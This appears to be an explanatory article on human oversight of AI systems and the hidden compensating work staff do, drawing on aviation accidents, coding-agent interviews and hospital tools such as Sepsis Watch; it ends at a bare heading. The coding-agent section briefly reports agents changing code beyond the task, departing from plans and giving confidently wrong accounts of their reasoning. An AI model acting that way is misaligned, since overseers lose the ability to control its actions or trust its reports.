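# Human oversight workload when staff make up for gaps in AI system design

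## The work of overseeing an AI system, and the gaps it fills

Human oversight is the work of monitoring an AI system while it is in use, judging its outputs, and stepping in when needed. Hospitals, banks, universities and government offices use AI systems to draft, sort, score and recommend, and they commonly ask a member of staff to review the output before it is acted on. They do this partly because of laws such as Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk systems, and partly because software cannot be held responsible for a mistake. The difficulty of this work was recognized before today's AI systems existed. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation, including that automating the easy parts of a job leaves people with the hard ones. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work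 with machines, have studied the problem since.

In practice, overseeing an AI system involves more than checking its output. AI systems often lack something the job requires, such as a fact about the case or an exception to a rule, and staff supply it. Compensating work is everything staff do to fill these gaps. It takes time, and employers seldom plan for it.

### Using, checking and explaining

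Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. They call it deliberate because an employer has to name the people who oversee, train them and give them a place in the organisation. They had high-risk uses in mind. An office worker who is given a writing assistant and told to check its results has had none of that preparation, but still monitors the system and steps in. A looser definition that includes this worker is more useful for ordinary workplaces.

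According to the framework, overseers can monitor well only if they have the relevant information, notice the cues in it and interpret them correctly. To intervene, they need permission, skill and willingness to act, and an action they can carry out in the time available. A reviewer who has no permission to change outputs, for example, can spot a wrong one but cannot correct it.

Gaube and colleagues treat "user" and "overseer" as roles that the same person may hold. Their example is a radiologist who reads scans with a diagnostic tool, overrides the tool's finding on one patient, and reports a pattern of errors to people who can correct the system. Someone in both roles usually also has to explain the result to a patient, a customer or a manager. *Clinicians' Attitudes and Perceptions on the Adoption of AI*, a review of studies in mental health care, found that clinicians were hesitant about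 AI partly because they felt unprepared to use it, oversee it and explain its results.

Using an AI system, checking its output and explaining that output make different demands on staff. Using a system well mostly means getting through the work faster. Checking has no natural end, as Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, points out in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an article on the Kansas Press Association's site. She writes that people generally know when something they are making is good enough, but a checker is looking for an error that may not exist, without knowing where it might be or what kind of error it is. Finding one starts another round of correcting and rechecking. Explaining an output requires knowing the reasons for it, and staff may not know them even when the output is right. In Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026), a survey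 of 6,000 people who work mainly on computers, 41% of AI users said they sometimes deliver work they could not explain if asked.

Employers often leave the division of these jobs vague. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* reports interviews with 55 people in health care across four European countries, in which an unclear distribution of tasks and responsibilities was a recurrent source of tension. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, found the same uncertainty in workshops with a simulated task. They gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Participants often went through every test one by one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches with a narrower aim, such as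 making sure that borderline cases were graded fairly. One of their main requests was for a clear understanding of their role. The workshops cannot show how common the problem is, but participants could not tell what doing the job properly meant even though they had only one of the three jobs to do.

### Four kinds of design gap

A design gap is a difference between what developers built a system to handle and what the job requires. Four kinds come up repeatedly.

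The first gap is missing context. For example, a scheduling tool sends a technician to a customer who cancelled by telephone that morning, because the cancellation isn't recorded where the tool can use it. In a survey by Glean, 53% of workers said that their AI tools can't access important information they need. Glean sells software that connects AI tools to company information, so it has an interest in that finding. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (Li and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes between two kinds of missing facts. Some are in a database, and a better-connected system could fetch them. Others exist only in the live situation, such as whether an angry customer wants sympathy or a refund, and a person has to find them out.

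The system may also lack a rule, or have the rule without its exceptions. In Li and Zhao's example, a policy tells staff to empathise with an upset customer before discussing a solution, and the system keeps empathising with someone who only wants to know the refund amount. Experienced staff know where the policy stops working because they remember the time it failed, but nobody wrote that down, so the system applies the rule without exception. Li and Zhao's argument is conceptual and they do not count cases, though it fits well with older field studies of how people use manuals.

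Staff also have to resolve outputs that disagree. If two tools report different sales totals for the same month, for example, an analyst has to decide which one goes to the board. Workday's *The Copy/Paste Economy* (2026), another vendor's survey, found that 82% of 6,100 professionals spend significant time coordinating across teams, moving data between tools and reconciling conflicting reports. The figure combines all three activities, so the share who mainly reconcile reports could be much smaller. Staff create some of the disagreement themselves. Glean found that 60% of AI users run the same prompt through several tools because the first output was not good enough, which gives them more answers to compare.

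The last kind of gap is having no way to correct an error. For example, a nurse sees that a risk score is based on the wrong body weight, but the screen has no field for changing it. The nurse can ignore the score, phone someone or keep a private note. In a milder form of this gap, which is easier to overlook, staff can correct the output in front of them, but the correction never reaches the system, and the same error comes back the next day.

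In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) studied the harm linked to a related problem, a mismatch between the traits workers want in an AI system and the traits it shows. They used a language model to pick out workplace incidents from a public database built mostly on news reports, then asked workers which traits they would want in a system for the tasks involved, such as precise or basic, practical or imaginative. They counted an incident as a mismatch if the system had shown the opposite of a trait workers wanted and the incident would probably not have happened otherwise. Of the 214 incidents they could match to a task, 179 met this definition. That proportion is high, but it depends on a model's judgement of what would otherwise have happened, and incidents that reach the news are unusual. In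 most workplaces the gap causes no incident because someone fills it.

### Work as planned and work as done

Anyone who studies work would expect that somebody has to fill the gaps in an AI system's design. Early scientific management, the approach of Frederick Taylor and later Henry Ford, tried to prescribe each job in as much detail as possible. Researchers at the Tavistock Institute in London took the opposite view in the mid-twentieth century. *Advancing a sociotechnical systems approach to workplace safety* summarises their position that nobody can anticipate every situation, so actual work will always differ from prescribed work, and good design leaves workers room to adapt.

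Several fields have since named this difference. Hollnagel and Clay-Williams, in *Work-as-Imagined and Work-as-Done*, distinguish people's ideas of how work should go from the direct experience of those who do it, without calling one right and the other wrong. French-speaking ergonomists distinguish the task, which the employer prescribes, from the activity, which is what the worker actually does. According to *For a Psychosocial Approach to Decent Work*, they see the gap between the two as a sign of what the worker personally adds. In Julian Orr's study of photocopier technicians, which Li and Zhao discuss, for example, the technicians diagnosed faults by improvising and by trading "war stories" about odd machines. The stories preserved cases that the official documentation left out.

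Developers and managers configure an AI system from policies, procedures and past records, so it usually follows the work as planned, and staff handle whatever the plan leaves out. Fox and colleagues, in a 2023 study of frontline work with automation, called this work "patchwork". Çögenli (2026), in *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects*, describes it as the calibration, troubleshooting and repair that close the gap between what a technology is promised to do and what it does. Hospital staff do a lot of this repair work when a new system disrupts their routines.

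Testing before a purchase may not reveal the problem, and *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why. The model lays tasks out along a line, with points where the system is reliable and less reliable stretches between them. Average error (a variance, in the model) grows in proportion to the length of the stretch. A benchmark samples each stretch equally often, but workers' tasks fall anywhere on the line, so more of them land in the long stretches. If there are two stretches, of length 1 and length 9, counting each once gives an average length of 5. A task that falls at random has a nine in ten chance of landing in the long one, which raises the average to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2. The worker therefore meets about 1.6 times the average error that the buyer measured, though neither has made a mistake. If the buyer instead tested the system on a random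 sample of its own staff's cases, it would, in the model, measure the same average error that they meet.

### Why the work goes unrecorded

Job descriptions come from the plan, so compensating work tends to be missing from them. If they mention oversight, they may say only that a "human in the loop" will handle complex cases. Li and Zhao object that this does not specify a task. An instruction such as "Escalate when the customer's need type cannot be reliably determined" does, because the person then knows what to find out. Staff also have reasons not to report compensating work. HindSight, an aviation safety magazine, observes that people do some work that planners have not imagined and may not be told about. A workaround may break a rule, and reporting that a new system needs constant help can look like a complaint. The workaround also keeps the results acceptable, so there are no poor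 results to prompt someone to fix the system.

Tate and Yang (2026) write in *'Like drinking from a firehose'* that organisations have to budget for good oversight, and that naming a person to do it is not enough. Budgets miss these hours because they do not always fall on the team that saves time. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 survey respondents (18.9%) described AI as moving work downstream, with the sender skipping the review and the recipient having to verify claims or redo the work. The recipient's extra work goes unrecorded, even though the sender's department records a saving.

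Productivity figures also often leave out the work done after the first draft. In an example from SmarterArticles' *Botsitting* (2026), a task that used to take twenty minutes now takes five minutes of generation and fifteen of checking and correcting. The total is unchanged, but a dashboard that tracks only generation time shows a fourfold improvement. The article quotes Glean's definition of "botsitting" as the "largely unrecognized, unbudgeted, and untracked labor of making AI usable". Workers in Glean's survey estimated that they spend 6.4 hours a week on botsitting and that AI saves them 11 hours a week. They may already have allowed for botsitting when they estimated the 11 hours. If so, subtracting 6.4 from 11, as SmarterArticles does, counts it twice.

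An employer that measures results carefully can still miss the effort behind them. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who choose how much to delegate to an AI system and how hard to verify its output. The workers bear the effort of verifying, while their institution judges them by outcomes. In the model, some workers rationally delegate too much and check too little, without being lazy or biased, and small differences in how reliably people can verify lead to sharply different behaviour. Good average results are therefore weak evidence that anyone is checking, although the model does not establish how many real workers check too little.

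### Workload, overload, fatigue and burnout

Studies of this work often conflate workload, overload, fatigue and burnout. Workload is the time and mental effort a job demands in a given period, and a high workload is not in itself harmful. For oversight, the most useful measure is the review load, the staff time needed to check outputs in a given period compared with the time available. Overload begins when a job demands more than a person can do in that period, so they skip something or do it badly. Fatigue is a temporary loss of energy and attention after sustained effort, and rest reverses it. Burnout is a lasting response to work stress, marked by exhaustion, detachment from the job and a reduced sense of effectiveness.

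Workload and fatigue don't always rise together. An overloaded reviewer may approve everything unread and finish the day without being tired, while someone watching a screen on which almost nothing goes wrong may tire despite having very little to do. A survey by the consultancy BCG (2026) found that two-thirds of regular AI users report higher job satisfaction and 41% report increased cognitive load. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so some people must have reported both, and it would be a mistake to read the 41% as a count of people burning out.

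Other reports are harder to interpret. Glean found that 50% of workers whose AI tools lack context feel "worn out" by AI, against 18% of other workers, but "worn out" could mean brief tiredness or lasting exhaustion. Sandle (2026), in *AI brain fry*, lists "brain fry", cognitive fatigue and information overload together, although overload is a condition of the work and fatigue is a state of the person. Tate and Yang describe reviewers who receive more than they can read, then experts who "suffer from burnout". They base this on an industry panel and on organisations they spoke with, and report no measurement of burnout. Their account is good evidence that reviewers feel overloaded, but burnout still needs to be measured.

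### A benefits office

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues note that public welfare caseworkers have used AI eligibility tools that misclassified vulnerable people, denying them benefits or delaying their support.

In a hypothetical benefits office, an AI system reads incoming claims and recommends a decision on 400 of them a day. It flags 80 of those for human review and leaves the other 320 unflagged. Caseworkers use the system to get through the day's claims. They also check its recommendations and explain decisions to claimants who ask.

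## How automation surprises the people who supervise it

Suppose the 80 claims that the benefits office's system flags each day are the difficult ones, with missing papers or unusual households. Before the office had the system, caseworkers learned to handle such claims by deciding hundreds of ordinary ones. A caseworker who starts today decides few ordinary claims but still has to handle the difficult ones and notice when the system goes wrong.

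### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in process plants, where operators watch over machinery that mostly runs itself. Bainbridge argues that the designer sees the operator as unreliable, so automates as much of the job as possible and leaves the operator whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. These leftover tasks may not add up to a sensible job, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting the person who does them. The remaining work is mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

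Operators need practice to keep the skills required to take over from an automated system. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots back and forth. Bainbridge pointed out that an experienced operator who has only been watching may have become a novice again. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience.

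Someone who has only been watching also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who has to step in at once acts on very little information.

Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Alarms help, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log may not help, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the person supervising it can't reliably tell which of its decisions are wrong, only whether they look acceptable. In one study she cited, computer assistance made performance worse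 because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

She concludes that the systems that fail least may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. This conflicts with the usual reasons for buying automation. Her paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, but the problem it describes has persisted. Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*, observe that reliable modern aircraft give crews little exposure to surprises. They cite research in which pilots' responses varied widely when an emergency came unexpectedly and in a form they had not practised.

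### What makes a surprise

Bainbridge's operator at least knows that something has failed. An automation surprise begins earlier, while the supervisor still thinks that all is well. It is an event in which an automated system does something its supervisor did not expect, or fails to do what the supervisor expected. Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings gave the standard account in a 1997 handbook chapter, and Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, restate it. Surprises are most likely when three conditions occur together:

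- The system acts on its own, without an instruction immediately beforehand.
- The operator has an incomplete or mistaken picture of how the system works.
- The system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and what it will do next.

Much of the trouble in cockpits involves modes, the settings that determine what an automatic system controls and how. Some modes change automatically, and a crew that misses the change will misjudge what the aircraft will do next. Although displays report the system's status, pilots usually discover the mistake when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they may have little time to recover.

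Most of these misunderstandings do no harm because people compensate for them. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they taught crews fixed recipes, avoided some features, and left pilots to learn many of the modes on the job. This keeps flights safe but also makes the design look better than it is.

### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009 a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The official account is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010). Dekker (2009) analysed the accident as an automation surprise in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, which the Board commissioned.

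The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The left one gave a false reading of −8 feet but registered no fault. The crew knew of a problem with it and were flying on the right-hand autopilot, which used the right altimeter. Nothing in their manuals suggested that this precaution was inadequate, but the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, was still using height readings from the left altimeter.

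Air traffic control had kept the aircraft high and turned it towards the runway close in, so it had to descend and slow down at the same time, which required idle engines. The false height then triggered an autothrottle mode meant for the last 27 feet of a landing. In that mode, the autothrottle holds the engines at idle and no longer maintains speed. The display showed "RETARD", the same word that appears for an ordinary descent mode, and for about 70 seconds the aircraft descended and slowed as the crew wanted.

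The aircraft should have stopped slowing down at 144 knots, the speed the crew had selected, but it didn't. They were still working through the landing checklist when it fell below that speed at 750 feet. The autopilot kept raising the nose to hold the descent path as the speed dropped. At 126 knots, the frame of the speed indicator changed colour and began to flash. At 460 feet, the control column shook to warn that the wings were about to lose lift. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, but then the captain took over the controls, and the autothrottle, which was still on, pulled the levers back. By the time the levers went fully forward, nine seconds after the warning began, the aircraft had stalled at about 350 feet, too low to recover.

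The crash meets all three of Woods and Sarter's conditions. The autothrottle changed mode without a command, the manuals left out which altimeter it used, and the display used the same word for two different modes. Dekker adds that the crew had to notice something that didn't happen. In most surprises the aircraft does something unexpected, but here it kept doing what they had asked for, and the only sign of trouble was that it hadn't stopped. Bainbridge had warned about failures like this and recommended that automatic systems fail obviously.

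The Board and Dekker differ on how much the crew should have caught. The Board's explanation includes the crew's failure to monitor speed and pitch. It also says the airline's procedures required them to abandon the landing because they had not finished their preparations by 1,000 feet. Dekker found no persuasive evidence that they were rushing. He argues that telling pilots to distrust the automation and watch it more closely contradicts decades of research and leaves the aircraft vulnerable to the same single fault. The captain had almost 11,000 hours on the 737. Abandoning the landing might well have saved this flight, but the next crew would still not have known which altimeter the autothrottle used. According to The New York Times' *A Decade Later, Dutch Officials Publish a Study Critical of Boeing*, the Board published Dekker's study only after the newspaper had reported its findings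 in detail.

Boeing had known about the fault for years. In 2004 its safety review board discussed two flights on which false altimeter readings had triggered the landing mode, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. Boeing concluded that this was not a safety problem, partly because pilots would have enough warning to intervene. The design therefore depended on crews to compensate for a fault they had no information about. Boeing's information was also incomplete, because pilots reported only some of the faults. Two crews who had a similar problem shortly before the crash could not reproduce it on the ground and did not report it.

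Automation can surprise the people supervising it even when no sensor is faulty. According to the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, a pilot unintentionally changed the autothrottle's mode on Asiana Airlines flight 214, which crashed at San Francisco in 2013. The aircraft was too high on its approach, and when the pilot moved the thrust levers to idle, the autothrottle switched to a mode in which it does not control airspeed.

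### How often surprises happen

Accident reports can't show how common surprises are on ordinary flights. De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used a survey of 200 airline pilots recruited through the Dutch pilots' association, pilots' websites and pre-flight briefings. The pilots, who had a median of 7,500 flying hours, described the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" De Boer and Hurts, in *Automation surprise*, estimated from the same survey that a pilot has about three surprises a year. The median pilot made 28 flights a month, so this is roughly one surprise per hundred flights. Nine in ten of the surprises pilots described did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one of all those reported caused damage.

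Of the 176 pilots who said how they discovered their last automation surprise, 89% noticed it themselves, 7% learned of it from an alert, and 5% heard about it from a fellow pilot. Alerts and fellow pilots apparently catch few surprises, but the survey leaves out those that nobody caught, because pilots can't report a mode change they never noticed.

De Boer and Dekker used the answers to compare two explanations. One is that pilots trust the automation too much and stop checking it. The other is that pilots interpret what they see through their existing picture of the system until the mismatch becomes too large to ignore. The researchers favour the second, noting that 59% of pilots said the surprise had not reduced their trust and only 12% cited too much trust as a cause.

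I find this less convincing than the count of surprises.

Pilots who trust a system too much may not know that they do. In De Boer and Dekker's survey, the most common cause pilots gave for automation surprises was a system malfunction, at 63%. De Boer and Dekker reinterpret these reports as pilots misunderstanding equipment that was working correctly. This may be true of many cases, because certified aircraft systems seldom malfunction, but they could not confirm it from the survey, and equipment does sometimes fail, as the altimeter did on flight 1951.

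### Why the work piles up when something goes wrong

Once supervisors notice a problem, they have to find out what it is, tell other people and do something about it, often all at once. Woods and Patterson (2000), in *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands*, call this escalation. Their example is a space shuttle launch in which controllers saw the hydraulic fluid in a power unit drop unexpectedly. They first calculated that the leak was not bad enough to abort the mission. While the shuttle was still climbing, they informed the flight director and looked for a way to protect the system and learn more about the leak. They decided to shut down the power units in a different order, which meant changing the plan and telling the astronauts. Engineers and other controllers then asked for information, and meetings followed about docking and re-entry.

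Mission control's on-call staff studied each mission in advance, and controllers could follow one another's conversations over shared audio channels, so fewer people needed a separate briefing. A reviewer working alone in an office may have neither advantage.

Automation can save work when people have little to do and add work when they are busiest. Earl Wiener, who studied Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines for three years in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (1989), coined the term "clumsy automation" for this. For example, a flight computer saves effort during a quiet cruise, but the crew may have to reprogram it shortly before landing if air traffic control changes the runway. Wiener also observed in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* that these cockpits require less physical work but a lot of planning and monitoring.

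Average workload can hide clumsy automation. Suppose the benefits system saves a caseworker one hour on each of 19 working days. On the twentieth, a new rule about rent takes effect, but the system keeps applying the old one. The caseworker, whose day was already full, spends nine extra hours finding the affected claims, warning colleagues and telephoning claimants. Over the month the system has still saved ten hours, or half an hour a day, so a manager who looks only at the average will see an improvement.

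Explanations from the system can also add to peak workload. Woods and Patterson describe early diagnostic programs that explained their reasoning only after reaching a conclusion, when operators were already dealing with the fault. Operators then also had to read the explanation and compare it with the other data, and they coped by ignoring the program.

### Developers who oversee AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps with limited human direction. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers who use agents to write code. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. Twelve participants used agents daily, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. The researchers let participants explain what oversight meant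 to them and asked what they did before, during and after an agent's work.

Much of the oversight came before the agent started. Developers wrote standing instructions, limited what the agent could do and listed things it must never delete. They then planned the task with the agent, splitting it into small pieces they could test separately. One participant sometimes wrote the most important piece of code by hand to show the agent what to do. Some of this preparation made up for context the agent lacked. For example, a developer told the agent to use Python even though that seemed obvious from the project.

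Participants rarely watched an agent while it ran. They talked most about reviewing the finished code, which was difficult because they had not written it. One spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. An agent asked to fix one problem might also change other parts of the code, so developers felt they had to review all of it again.

The participants used shortcuts to keep up. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also skimmed summaries and file changes for anything odd. When they didn't know the subject, they tended to trust the agent, which the researchers consider a sign of automation bias. One participant released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when the results agreed.

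Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can read everything an agent produces and still work quickly. That is fair, but the shortcuts have predictable weaknesses. An agent can depart from its plan, and two agents can make the same mistake. Other research cited in the study found that code can also pass its tests and still not work. The researchers relied on interviews and did not inspect the code, so they cannot say how many errors got through.

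### How far the comparison with the cockpit holds

Woods and Sarter's three conditions apply to these developers. Agents act without step-by-step instructions. Developers often didn't understand well how the agents worked, including one whose agent came from another team, which had probably chosen the model. The feedback was also weak. The crew of flight 1951 had one ambiguous word on a display, while developers had long accounts of the agent's reasoning, which one participant estimated were confidently wrong about 10% of the time.

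Bainbridge's point about practice probably applies as well. Developers who write less code get less practice at the skill they need to review it, although the study did not measure any loss of skill. The developer who was new to Go had never developed that skill.

The comparison is weaker for modes. An autothrottle has a fixed set of them, and engineers can write down what each one does. The crew of flight 1951 lacked a fact that Boeing could have put in a manual. Nobody can write an equivalent list for an agent, which, as one participant said, sometimes follows instructions and sometimes goes off on a tangent. Pilots also train on an aircraft type before they fly passengers in it, whereas developers in the study mostly learned by using the agents, and some had never changed the default settings.

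Certified cockpit equipment fails so rarely that pilots get little practice at handling failures. AI agents made mistakes often enough that developers expected them, and one developer reviewed an agent's code more strictly than a colleague's. Bainbridge noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience. If agents become more reliable, the people who oversee them will lose some of that practice, making their position more like a pilot's.

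Unlike pilots, who can't pause an aircraft, developers can also stop an agent. One participant found that redirecting a confused agent seldom worked, and preferred to halt it, rewrite the instructions and start again. But stopping doesn't help if the agent has already done something irreversible, such as erasing a database.

The study provides less evidence about long tasks because participants gave their agents small ones, which may be why they didn't need to watch the agents run. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, the researchers' company, and most of the 17 had generous computing budgets. An organisation with longer tasks and fewer resources could find oversight considerably harder.

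Mistakes in office work can also stay hidden much longer than mistakes in a cockpit. Pilots usually discover a surprise when the aircraft behaves oddly, but faulty code may run for months before anyone notices. In the benefits office, a wrong refusal among the 320 unflagged claims looks the same as a correct one, and caseworkers may learn of it only if the claimant appeals.

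## How staff repair an AI system's fit with the workplace

Besides compensating for automation surprises, staff do a lot of routine work to make a system's output useful to the people who need it. They telephone a colleague, keep a list on paper or read a second record. Sociologists described this work in hospitals and offices decades before AI systems arrived there.

### Articulation work and invisible work

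Anselm Strauss, an American sociologist who studied hospitals, used the term articulation work for the effort of fitting people's tasks together and getting them back on course when plans change. If a patient's scan runs late, for example, someone has to ring the ward, bring another patient forward and tell the surgeon. Treatment depends on these tasks, although they aren't treatment themselves.

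In *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, Star and Strauss (1999) asked why some work is invisible. The worker may be out of sight, like a domestic servant whose employers notice only the clean rooms, or everyone may see the worker but treat the work as background, as happens with much of nursing. Star and Strauss warned that managers who can see a task may pay for it, but can also time it and standardise it. Staff may therefore have good reasons to be wary of a plan to log all the work they do to make up for an AI system's gaps.

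Les Gasser (1986), in *The Integration of Computing and Routine Work*, studied ordinary computer use in several organisations. He found that people dealt with a poor match between a system and their work in three ways:

- Fitting means changing the system or the work around it, such as moving a deadline until after the computer's overnight run.
- Augmenting means adding work to make up for the mismatch, such as checking data before entering it.
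- Working around means using the system in a way its designers did not intend, or avoiding it. Some people knowingly entered false data to get the result they needed, and others kept duplicate records by hand.

These organisations relied on systems with known, recurring errors. Poor fit was common even where people considered computing a success.

### Sepsis Watch

Repair work is compensating work that restores the routines, relations and information flows a new system has disrupted. One of the best-documented cases began in 2018 at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, with a tool for detecting sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can make organs fail. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) report in *The Human Body is a Black Box* that about one in five patients admitted there developed sepsis, and about one in ten of those died during their stay.

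The hospital had already tried automatic warnings. For certain high-risk patients, a message popped up in the electronic record more than 100 times a day, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications.

The hospital's new tool, Sepsis Watch, went live in the emergency department in November 2018. Every hour, an AI model estimated how likely each patient was to develop sepsis within the next four hours. A separate program checked every five minutes whether any patient already met the hospital's criteria for sepsis. An app showed each patient as a coloured card: black for those who met the criteria, red for high risk, orange for medium and yellow for low. A red card required a score above 60%, and at that threshold about one alert in five was correct.

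To spare the emergency doctors more pop-ups, the hospital gave the app to its rapid response nurses, who help with deteriorating patients throughout the building. One nurse per 12-hour shift carried the tablet alongside other duties. The nurse had to phone the senior emergency doctor about every black or red card, and the doctor decided whether to treat. The nurse then followed up on the tests and drugs due over the next three and six hours. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports that in a trial run before the launch, about 14 patients a day met the criteria and about seven were at high risk.

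Under this arrangement, nurses had to ring senior doctors they had often never met, about patients they had not seen. Hao (2023), in *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*, quotes one nurse's reaction: "Are you kidding me?" The designers specified these calls but left nurses to work out how to make them succeed.

For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020), Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors in early 2019. Nurses often grouped patients by area of the department, so one call covered several, and avoided calling just before a change of shift. Some first asked how the doctor was, or whether it was a good time, to judge how busy the doctor was. They also read the patient's record before calling so they could answer questions and show they had looked into the case. The designers had not planned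 for this. In Gasser's terms, the nurses fitted their calls to the department's routine and augmented the app by reading the records themselves.

Hao writes that nurses made only one call a day. The nurses say they grouped calls by area, which is more plausible because a warning about the next four hours would be out of date by the next day.

### What the calls cost, and what became of the tool

Nurses sometimes waited an hour or two to reach a doctor who was resuscitating another patient. In the early weeks, some doctors feared that the calls would expose them to malpractice suits, and nurses had to handle that fear over the phone. Doctors also asked nurses to explain scores that the app didn't explain. Nurses felt uneasy about assessing patients from a screen, so they often waited for more results before calling, which lost some of the model's early warning. One doctor described every call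 as "completely disruptive to workflow".

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied the project for Data & Society, a research institute. They concluded that nurses did most of the repair work, including emotional labour (managing their own and other people's feelings as part of the job). Data & Society's summary describes such work as often hidden and undervalued.

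The nurses took pride in the new role despite its burdens, and one preferred it to lifting and cleaning patients on the ward. Four of the 15 people Sandhu and colleagues interviewed had helped develop the tool, so their accounts may be more favourable than most. Interviews also can't establish how many hours the calls took. Duke estimated that its staff spent about 8,000 hours building and introducing Sepsis Watch, or roughly four years of full-time work for one person. That estimate excludes the students and trainees who helped.

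Duke removed some of the extra work after staff complained. Nurses no longer had to call about patients whose doctors had already ruled out sepsis or started treatment. When a treatment was overdue, they could call the patient's bedside nurse instead of going through the nurse in charge of intake.

Sepsis Watch spread to the emergency departments of Duke's two community hospitals in June 2019, but how much it helped patients is less clear. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed the tool, says the hospital's compliance with the three-hour treatment steps doubled after the launch. The Institute must be using a different measure from Sendak and colleagues, because 51% of their patients already received the three main steps on time before the launch, and doubling that rate would put it above 100%.

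The hospital's registered trial enrolled 32,003 patients and is complete, but its ClinicalTrials.Veeva entry, *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, gives no results. The trial also had no comparison group, so it could not separate the effect of the model from the effect of the calls. In *Repairing Innovation*, a summary of Elish and Watkins's report, Royer (2020) writes that they wondered whether patients may have received better care because a nurse kept reminding doctors about sepsis.

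Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, later tested the model on records of 205,005 past visits to another health system's emergency departments. In pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without, the model scored the patient with sepsis higher 91% to 96% of the time, depending on the site. This is strong evidence that the model works elsewhere, but a test on past records doesn't cover the nurses' work. Axios' *Durham startup wants to help health care systems navigate AI* (2025) reported that in October 2025 a start-up co-founded by Mark Sendak, one of the developers, was offering Sepsis Watch to other hospitals, which will still have to decide who makes the calls if they adopt it.

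### Apotti and repair that leads nowhere

In the same month that Sepsis Watch went live, Peijas Hospital in southern Finland began using Apotti, a records system for health care and social services. Apotti is much broader than Sepsis Watch and mostly not AI, but it also guides staff towards standard ways of working and collects data on what they do. The regional consortium behind it had made usability a priority, and hundreds of health professionals had helped to adapt the underlying software from the American company Epic.

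Doctors still found the system slow, badly translated and poor at showing them what they needed to know about a patient. In a 2021 survey, fewer than 10% of doctors in the region agreed that their information systems helped improve the quality of care, down from 44% before Apotti. The managing director of the company that runs Apotti had said the previous year the benefits might appear only after years of use.

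In *The Darker Qualities of Repair*, Ruckenstein describes four workshops with doctors in March 2023, more than four years after the launch of Apotti. Ruckenstein argues that articulation work, which gets a task back on course, is too hopeful a term for what these doctors did, because they repeated the same corrections and nothing improved. Ruckenstein divides this repair into corrective clicks, workflow fixes and cosmetic repair, and describes it as a burden that can both deepen and mask an organisation's problems. Some health professionals also took on formal supporting roles, spending between 10% and 50% of their time on Apotti.

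Developers consulted future users in both Durham and Helsinki, so consultation can't explain why repair worked better in Durham. Scale may be part of the reason. Sepsis Watch did one job in one department, and its developers kept a large monitor in their office showing how it was running. When nurses complained, a monthly committee could change the rules. Apotti served a whole region, and one specialist called it a *jötkäle*, a word Finnish fishers use for an enormous fish. However, the workshops may have attracted doctors with grievances, and Ruckenstein accepts that other professionals may find Apotti helpful.

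### Patchwork

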